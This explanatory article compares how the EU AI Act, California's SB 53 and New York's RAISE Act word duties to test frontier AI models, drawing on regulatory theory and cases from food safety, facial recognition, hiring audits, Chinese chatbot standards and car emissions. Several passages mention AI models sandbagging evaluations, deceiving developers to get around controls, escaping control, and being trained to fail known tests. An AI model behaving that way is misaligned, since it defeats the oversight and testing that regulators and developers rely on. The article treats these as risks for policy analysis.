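# How AI laws and codes of practice word their requirements to test AI models

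## What must a law settle when it requires an AI model to be tested?

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. AI companies run such tests to compare products and to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have turned parts of that practice into legal duties for the developers of the most advanced models. The laws word the duty differently, and the wording determines whether a developer must run a particular test, run whatever test experts currently regard as best, or write its own testing plan and follow it.

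Doubts about voluntary testing motivated these laws. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, and in which the existing tests seemed to lack validity.

### The laws and the code

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products, must evaluate only models "with systemic risk", roughly the largest ones. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for these providers have applied since August 2025, according to a guide in the National Law Review. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

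The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, describes how a provider can meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter covers evaluation. Meta announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train the biggest models and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results.

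New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same developers as SB 53 and copies most of that law's duties. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

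Congress could still override the state laws. Federal attempts to do so have so far been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would stay in force.

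### How developers test a model

Most tests take one of four forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule. For example, a model might answer several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology in minutes, and a program would mark the answers. Benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone who has the questions can repeat them. They measure a model's knowledge better than its practical help to someone in a laboratory, and a model will score too high if its training data included the answers.

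In task-based tests, testers give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and check whether it succeeds. In red-teaming, people attack the model to make it do what its developer has tried to prevent. This produces a list of weaknesses rather than a score, and an empty list may only mean that the attackers had too little time.

A human uplift study compares how well one group of people does a task with the model's help and how well another does it with, for instance, only a search engine. This comes closest to testing what lawmakers worry about, which is whether a model makes a dangerous person more dangerous. But it needs volunteers, time and money, and small groups give noisy results.

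A low score on any of these is hard to interpret because it shows only what these particular testers got the model to do. Suppose a model fails nine hacking tasks out of ten. It may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it no debugging tool, a clumsy prompt and ten minutes of computing time. Its safety training may have made it refuse, in which case anyone who can train the refusals away can still use the skill. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ruling out these other explanations through better tools, better prompts, extra training or more computing time is called elicitation. A high score does not have the same problem because, unless the answers leaked, the model completed the tasks.

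A developer that wants to release a product usually wants a low score, so a rule that accepts low scores regardless of how hard the testers tried rewards poor testing.

### The parts of a testing duty

A law that requires testing has to settle, or knowingly leave open:

- which developers and models it covers;
- what risk the test must measure;
- by what method;
- what result is acceptable;
- who judges the testing;
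- what follows from a bad result;
- how the rule changes as the technology does.

California and New York define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Both laws exclude information that is available to the public elsewhere in substantially similar form. Comparing a model's help with what people can do using public sources is therefore a much better test of this risk than a quiz on textbook biology, which provides little evidence of it.

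The EU's "systemic risk" is wider and vaguer, covering effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code narrows the task by listing four risks that providers must always assess. According to CSET, these are loss of control, offensive cyber capability, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

None of the three laws names a test or sets a pass mark. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Signatories of the EU Code also choose their own risk levels, but they must fix measurable tiers in advance so that they cannot loosen them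 once a release is at stake.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judges compliance in the EU. In the two states, this is mainly the job of the attorney general, who can sue for civil penalties. New York adds an office called DIGIT inside its Department of Financial Services, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent compliance audits and takes effect at the start of 2027.

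The Code and the two state laws treat a bad test result differently. Under the Code, a provider releases a model only once it has reduced every systemic risk to a level it has declared acceptable. Neither state law directly forbids releasing a model that does badly. The developer must explain how it applies safeguards and how it weighs test results in deciding to deploy. It must also comply with its own framework, so a promise there not to release a model becomes enforceable. A dangerous test result is not in itself a reportable "critical safety incident" under these laws. The definition covers actual harm and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

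### Why the trigger is a number

Legislators most often use a number to define which models a law covers, and that number is the count of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and so does the pending FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

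In the EU, a model that crosses the 10²⁵ line is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest this by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so here too the company gains from a low score. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The states left no such discretion. A general-purpose model is a frontier model if and only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

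Both states add the computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then 2 × 10²⁵ more on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A company above the computing threshold with revenue of $400 million must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report incidents, but it need not publish a framework or summarise any risk assessment.

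SB 53's instructions to the state's Department of Technology for reviewing these definitions give a good reason to count operations, even though the worry is about abilities. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on all three, but a test of abilities does badly on the first, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

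The drawback of a compute threshold is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. As chips improve, 10²⁵ operations become cheaper and more firms cross the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the price at tens of millions of euros. Better training methods also let a model below the threshold match an older one above it. California's legislators acknowledged this problem when they wrote that models from smaller or less advanced developers may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

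So the threshold will need changing. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself through a delegated act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year from 2027, although an earlier draft of the California law gave the attorney general power over the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Legal certainty and technical adequacy

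People often judge such rules by their legal certainty and technical adequacy. Legal certainty is how well those who must follow or enforce a rule can tell in advance what complies. Technical adequacy is how well the resulting tests measure the risk the rule addresses. Hochul objected to the original RAISE Act on grounds of legal certainty, writing in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

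Suppose a statute permits the release of any model that answers fewer than 30 of 100 listed virology questions correctly. The developer and the regulator can both run the test in an afternoon and get much the same answer. But a company could train its model to fail those questions, and a model that fails them without such training may still do dangerous work once somebody connects it to a search engine. If the statute instead requires only "adequate testing for biological risk", good testers are free to do the right study. But a company that spends a year on testing and one that spends a weekend can both claim to have complied, and neither will know whether it has until a regulator or a court decides.

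### Where the details can sit

A legislature can leave the test method or the pass mark to documents that are easier to change than the statute. These documents differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

| Layer | Who writes it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Yes | The evaluation duty in Article 55; the 10²⁶ line in SB 53 |
| Regulation | An agency or executive body, under a power in the statute | Yes | A Commission delegated act on the 10²⁵ threshold; any rules DIGIT adopts |
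| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it gives a presumption of conformity with the law | A future standard for general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | Experts and stakeholders, with the AI Office steering | No, unless the Commission approves it by implementing act | The General-Purpose AI Code |
| Guidance | The regulator | No | The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 |
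| Developer's framework | The developer | In California and New York, yes, on the developer itself | The frameworks of large frontier developers |

Recital 117 of the EU AI Act (in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) treats codes of practice as a central tool that providers can rely on to demonstrate compliance. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have written common rules instead. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate as a voluntary tool, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. This is weaker than approval by implementing act, which would make the Code binding, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET credits the Code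 with one. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, but the AI Office can still find its evidence inadequate.

American drafters used fewer layers. DIGIT may make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and the Department of Financial Services has already issued guidance that sets quarterly dates for filing summaries of risk from internal use, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Technical standards apply only through the developer's framework, which must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the company does not have to adopt any particular standard. Most of the detail about testing is therefore in a document that the developer writes and can change, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

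## Should the law fix the test, the result or the developer's own process?

Rules that make a firm write its own safety plan are much older than AI law, and food plants, chemical works and oil companies have had to follow them. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares such rules with the alternatives by the stage of a firm's work that the law regulates. The stages are planning, acting and output, which includes both the product and its effects on other people, such as pollution or food poisoning.

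A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, governs the firm's actions by specifying what equipment to use or what steps to follow. A performance-based rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule governs the firm's planning. It requires the firm to study its own risks and write procedures to control them, and most versions also require it to follow those procedures and keep records.

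US pipeline law uses all three approaches, according to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). A prescriptive rule requires operators to protect steel pipes from corrosion by running a weak electric current through them. A performance-based rule sets a formula for the maximum operating pressure, and a designer can stay under that limit with thicker walls or stronger steel. The danger from people digging near a pipe depends on where the pipe runs, so each operator must write a damage-prevention programme for its own route.

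The National Academies add a fourth type, a general duty or liability for causing harm, which takes effect only after an accident. They also warn that people often call management-based rules "performance-based" because both types leave firms some freedom. A management-based rule requires no particular result, so a firm can follow its plan exactly and still have an explosion.

### When each type suits

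Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends on two conditions. If the government can cheaply measure the result it cares about, or something closely tied to it, a performance-based rule is workable. If the regulated firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable, the government can find a good method once and require it everywhere. The case for a management-based rule is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firms know things about their own risks that the government cannot easily learn.

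The National Academies consider the same two conditions, along with the regulator's capacity. British and Norwegian regulators examine offshore operators' safety plans before work starts, and they keep large expert staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities. Their American counterpart had about 125 inspectors, most of them used to working from checklists, for more than 2,000 facilities. When the American regulator began to require safety management systems, it made operators hire outside auditors. The firms' capacity matters too. Hundreds of small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to design a management system, and said they preferred direct instructions.

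A rule that is performance-based in form can still require a particular technology in practice. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut a tailpipe emission limit by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters, because nothing else available at the time would meet the limit.

The largest AI developers are few and, at any given moment, build broadly similar systems. But their methods change too fast to meet the requirement that methods also be stable, and the outcome is hard to measure. Under the 2003 framework, that points towards management-based rules.

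### One duty drafted three ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to find out whether a model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack unaided. In such an attack, the intruder breaks into one computer, steals passwords, uses them to reach other machines and finally takes or destroys something valuable. The clauses below are illustrations, with invented numbers. The prescriptive clause might read:

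> Before releasing a model, the developer shall run it on the 30 network-attack exercises in Schedule 1, ten times each, with the tools listed there and a limit of eight hours per run, and shall send the regulator the results.

An inspector would compare the developer's logs with the schedule to check that there were 300 runs, that the model had the right tools, and that the tested model is the one on sale. Someone with little knowledge of hacking could do this in a day or two.

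A careless developer could run all 300 attempts on a model whose safety training makes it refuse most of them, and file a low score. An evasive one could train the model to fail those 30 exercises but keep its ability to attack other networks. Even an honest developer would learn less each year as real attacks became less like the exercises in the schedule, and it would have no legal reason to look for a better test. The clause also sets no pass mark, so a developer could report 300 successes and still release the model.

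The performance-based clause sets a limit:

> The developer shall not release a model that, without human help, can take control of a simulated company network of 20 computers in more than 5% of attempts.

The inspector now needs a simulated network, people who know how to get the best out of a model, and access to a version that does not refuse. The result also depends on chance. A model with a true success rate of 10%, twice the 5% limit, will still fail all 20 attempts about 12% of the time (0.9^20). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the inspector needs 59 attempts with no successes.

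A careless developer would stop at 20 attempts, while an evasive one could run sets of 20 until it got a clean set, which would take about eight sets on average, and submit only that one. More attempts would not make up for poor elicitation.

The National Academies describe two weaknesses of performance-based rules that also apply to AI testing. Firms may "teach to the test", meeting the measure without reducing the danger. Regulators may choose whatever is easiest to measure. For example, a simulated network without defenders is easier to build than one with a security team watching it, but it is a poorer guide to how a model would perform in a real attack.

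The management-based clause leaves the test to the developer:

> The developer shall publish a plan that states how it will find out whether a model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack without human help, what result it would treat as dangerous, and what it would then do. It shall follow the plan before each release, keep records of its tests and decisions, and review the plan every year.

The last requirement is standard for this type of rule. Coglianese gives "Reevaluate and revise safety management plan at regular intervals" as an example in slides on the National Academies' report.

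An inspector would check that the plan covers each point and that the records match it, but the clause sets no standard for judging whether the plan is good. A careless developer could promise a multiple-choice quiz on network security, run it and file the score. An evasive developer could define "dangerous" as something far beyond what it expects the model to do, such as shutting down a national power grid. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same problem in food safety, where a firm can most easily leave out of its plan the hazards that only it has the expertise to spot.

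They also use a small calculation to show why a firm might not look for improvements at all. Suppose that planning has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals something that helps only the public, on which the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm will not plan. A developer has the same incentive to avoid a cyberattack test if a bad result would delay a profitable release. A law that only requires developers to act on what they find therefore gives them a reason to find little, so it must also require them to look.

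### Results in food, chemicals and pollution

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to analyse where contamination could occur, set their own limits at each critical point, monitor those points and keep records. Salmonella in the department's samples later fell by about 10 to 60 percent from the baseline, depending on the product. Nationally, illness from seven bacteria tracked by health officials fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, warn that they are simple before-and-after comparisons. The department also set numerical limits for Salmonella and E. coli, which may explain part of the declines.

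Compliance with the planning rule was poor. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them. In 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant it oversaw, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, and they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

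The Food and Drug Administration did no better with fish processors. It inspected them once a year, and in about half of the inspections the product line under review was not running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

The evidence is thinner for chemical safety. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators began to require firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write operating procedures. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace safety agency adopted its rule only in 1992 and the environmental agency in 1996, so much of that decade came before the rules. The National Academies also cite a study in which some smaller chemical firms moved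 chemicals off-site to stay under the amount that triggered the law. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the risk.

Massachusetts required firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plans, but it did not require the firms to carry them out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The state credited the law with part of a 41 percent fall in toxic chemical use and an 87 percent fall in emissions over the 1990s. But many other New England states, which had no comparable programme, also cut emissions faster than the national average.

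Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, dealt with that problem by comparing plants across states. Fourteen states adopted such planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and she followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in those states and others. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is the best evidence here that planning rules change what firms do, although the states that adopted them may have differed in other ways. Plants also report their own releases, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push the reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

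The National Academies, citing Bennear's study among others, concluded that improvements in firms' behaviour may be hard to sustain, because once a firm has dealt with the easy problems, planning can become paperwork. Some people in the offshore industry use the term "pencil-whipping" for thick documentation that has little connection to what workers do. Coglianese and Nash noted in *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) that there were few empirical studies, and in 2018 the National Academies still found systematic research lacking.

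All of this evidence concerns harms that occur often enough to be counted. Researchers can compare pounds of toxic waste across 31,000 plants, but AI incidents that kill more than 50 people are too rare for that kind of comparison. The National Academies accept that a fall in the risk of rare catastrophes may be impossible to prove, and they suggest that regulators track near misses instead.

### How the AI laws mix the types

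None of the AI laws is purely one type, and most of their testing duties are management-based.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive parts | Evaluate the model; under the Code, always assess four named risks | Publish a framework, and summaries of risk assessments at release; report critical safety incidents; publish material changes to the framework within 30 days |
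| Performance-based parts | Under the Code, release a model only when each systemic risk is at an acceptable level, which the developer defines | None in the statute, but a limit that the developer puts in its own framework binds it |
| Management-based parts | Set measurable risk tiers in advance, assess the model against them and reduce the risks | Explain how the company sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and applies safeguards; then comply with the framework |

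The prescriptive parts of the state laws mostly concern documents and deadlines, which are easier to check than the quality of a test.

A signatory in effect writes its own version of the 5% in the performance-based clause for offensive cyber capability, one of the Code's four risks. In California or New York, a developer could also write "we will not release a model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts", and the attorney general could enforce that number. If the developer wrote only that it "considers cyber test results before release", there would be no number to enforce, so a cautious company lawyer would prefer that vaguer wording.

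The two state laws go further than the Massachusetts pollution law, which kept firms' plans secret and did not require firms to follow them. New York could also use DIGIT's rule-making power to move towards prescriptive rules without a new statute.

### Can a regulator judge a plan if it cannot measure the risk?

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the fullest argument for management-based AI rules. A regulator that sets a design standard or a safety test assumes that the products are fairly stable and that it understands what goes wrong with them. AI systems vary in their construction, training data and uses, and they change quickly, so Coglianese and Crum think uniform design standards or performance tests are unrealistic for AI as a whole. They prefer "leashes", meaning flexible rules that require firms to monitor their systems at every stage. They make an exception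 for narrow uses. An AI-assisted car brake, for example, can take the same test as any other brake.

Much of their argument rests on how varied AI systems are, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to hiring software. That point is weaker against laws that cover a small group of very large models and a short list of dangers. The difficulty of measurement is a stronger argument there, because the catastrophes that the state laws describe are too rare to count, and a low score on a substitute such as the simulated network is weak evidence of safety.

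The obvious objection to management-based rules is that they leave the hard judgement to the firm, which usually wants to release its product. A regulator that cannot tell whether a model could take over a network may not be able to tell whether the developer's test would have detected that ability. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that make other kinds of rule unworkable also make it harder for government to define "good management".

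The meat inspections suggest that judging a company's own plans is hard, but that part of the difficulty is staffing. Inspectors stationed in the plants could not judge the plans, yet the department's in-depth reviews found incomplete hazard analyses in 42 of 47 cases. Reviewers with the right expertise could tell that a plan had missed something, even though they could not measure how safe the meat was. The same could hold for AI. An expert does not need to know a model's true ability to see that a multiple-choice quiz doesn't test whether it can carry out a multi-step attack.

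A law can also use different approaches for different parts of the problem, as the meat rules did by adding numerical limits to the plans. Since a high score is easier to trust than a low one, a statute could attach consequences to any successful attack on a simulated network, whoever ran the test, and let the developer's plan set out how to look for one. Such limits can fail in court. In 2001 a federal appeals court struck down the meat rules' Salmonella standard, holding that the statute did not authorise it because the standard partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

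## What happens when a law names a specific benchmark or test procedure?

A named-test rule specifies a particular benchmark, metric, procedure or pass mark in the law itself. The EU, Californian and New York laws on advanced models avoid such rules, but lawmakers have used them for narrower AI systems, and European regulators used one for car exhausts for decades. Most of these rules prescribe a test method, and some also require a particular result.

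### Virginia's 98 percent

In 2022 Virginia allowed its police to use facial recognition software approved by the state's purchasing division. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the division could approve only products that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The software had to have scored "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more of the test's datasets relevant to its intended use. It also had to show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups, though the law set no numerical limit. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year.

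The division still had to decide which test results needed to reach 98%. NIST runs two kinds of test, each on several datasets. In one-to-one tests, the software judges whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many tests, it searches a database for a face, as police do with a picture of a suspect. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* noted in April 2022 that 98% on one dataset was enough under the bill. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) was stricter, requiring 98% on at least five one-to-one datasets or at least three one-to-many datasets. An algorithm could therefore still get onto the approved list without any results for one-to-many searches, the kind that police carry out.

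The metric has a larger gap because "true positives" counts the correct matches that the software finds but not the wrong ones. Where the department relied on one-to-many results, it used scores with the matching threshold set at zero, as the heading of its list shows. At that setting the software always returns its closest match, however poor. If the suspect is not in the database, it returns a stranger, and this does not lower the score.

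The test also did not necessarily cover the software that police were running. The Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) noted that the vendor's algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance. NIST says developers can submit a new version to it only once every four months. The 2025 directive left each police department to ask its vendor whether the installed version was the one that had passed.

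The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, misstates the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", which would be a much harder test than the one in the code.

Virginia police have made too few facial recognition searches to show whether the rule improved their accuracy. No department reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). In a survey, 3 of 154 departments said they had used it. Most of the others cited a lack of money or had never considered it, and few blamed the compliance rules.

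### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias. An employer that uses such software must have had it audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit.

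The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specified the calculation in its rules. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 100 of 400 men (25%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), the impact ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

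The city's rules name a metric but set no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 meets this law once it has published that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine an employment decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is in breach or has decided that the law does not apply.

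In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department had most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement as reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

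Checking one impact ratio takes minutes, but that is little help to a regulator that does not know which employers should have calculated one.

### China's question banks

China comes closest to naming a specific test for general-purpose chatbots. Its rules on generative AI require a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, as the benchmark for that assessment. The document lists 31 risks, from inciting separatism to disclosing trade secrets. The company offering the service builds a bank of test questions covering all 31, draws at least 1,000 at random and checks the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks. The company also tests the model on at least 300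 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same numbers but moves most of them into an appendix headed "for Reference".

| Provision | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
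|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks | Required | Required |
| Refuse at least 95% of questions it should refuse | Required | Reference appendix |
| Refuse at most 5% of questions it should answer | Required | Reference appendix |
| At least 2,000 questions in the main bank | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Update the bank monthly | Recommended | Reference appendix |

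The recommended size of the question bank is 2,000, but under the 2024 document, failing to follow a recommendation ("should") does not affect the overall result. A provider could conform with a bank of 1,000 questions, provided that it was comprehensive and covered every risk. Press accounts often wrongly describe the test as a 2,000-question exam that a model must pass.

The 90% mark is also an average. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the recommended minimum of 50 on ethnic discrimination, a model that gave a discriminatory answer to all 50 and answered everything else safely would score 97.5%. None of the 31 risk categories is specifically for weapons or malware. The 2024 document tells providers to pay attention to both, and to AI that deceives people or copies itself, but sets no test or numerical requirement for any of them.

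Each company writes its own questions, so two companies that score 93% have taken different tests. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions "to optimize the model" and then testing it again. The clause does not instruct the company to keep those questions separate from those used in the formal assessment.

Specialised agencies now help companies train their chatbots to pass the tests, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The published pass marks have not made the outcome predictable, because officials also carry out their own audits. An employee of a company in Hangzhou, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said that the company failed the first time for a reason that "wasn't very clear" and passed on the second attempt after a process lasting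 months. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that a published pass mark gives little legal certainty if the regulator can also apply another test.

The limit on refusals is good drafting because without it a model could pass by refusing everything, but it may not achieve much when the company chooses the questions. Euronews (2026) reported a study in which researchers asked Chinese and foreign chatbots more than 100 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese chatbots often refused or repeated official positions. The study does not show that the test caused this, because Chinese law also restricts political content directly.

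### Car emissions and the known driving cycle

Car makers had a fixed laboratory test long before AI developers did. Until 2017 the EU approved new cars on the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver followed a 20-minute sequence of speeds on rollers. Every manufacturer knew the required speed at every second and could tune its engines to match.

*From Laboratory to Road*, a report by the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation (2016), estimated that real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and about 42% for those sold in 2015. The test had changed little in that time, but manufacturers had learned to do better on it, partly through permitted choices such as testing the lightest version of a car.

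In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University reported that Volkswagen diesel cars, measured on the road with portable equipment, emitted nitrogen oxides far above the legal limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and reduced them at other times, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

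Those cars had passed the named test, but the agency could still act because US law also bans defeat devices. Training a model to fail a known set of questions would be the AI equivalent of a defeat device.

From September 2017 the EU phased in a longer and faster laboratory cycle, together with a test on public roads that has no fixed sequence of speeds to tune cars for. The gap between official and on-road fuel use narrowed but did not close. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel on the road than their official figures, and that plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures.

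### How quickly AI benchmarks expire

The European driving cycle took many years to become a poor guide, but AI benchmarks can become one in months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction to the problem set accounts for little of this increase.

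Legislatures work more slowly. New York's RAISE Act went before the legislature in March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. If its sponsors had added a duty in July 2025 for any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4, no model would have come close at the time. By September 2026, still before the law takes effect, the leading model would have easily passed that threshold, and regulators could no longer have used the benchmark to tell which of the newest models was the most capable.

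The effect of saturation depends on how the law uses the score. If a high score triggers extra duties, saturation brings more and more models under those duties, including some that may not be especially dangerous. If a high score is a pass, as in China, saturation lets every company pass and the regulator learns nothing from the results.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software faults for models to repair, as a useful measure of coding ability. Its staff had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty automated tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark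 that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If a statute had required a minimum score of 90%, a good system could have failed because of the faulty tests.

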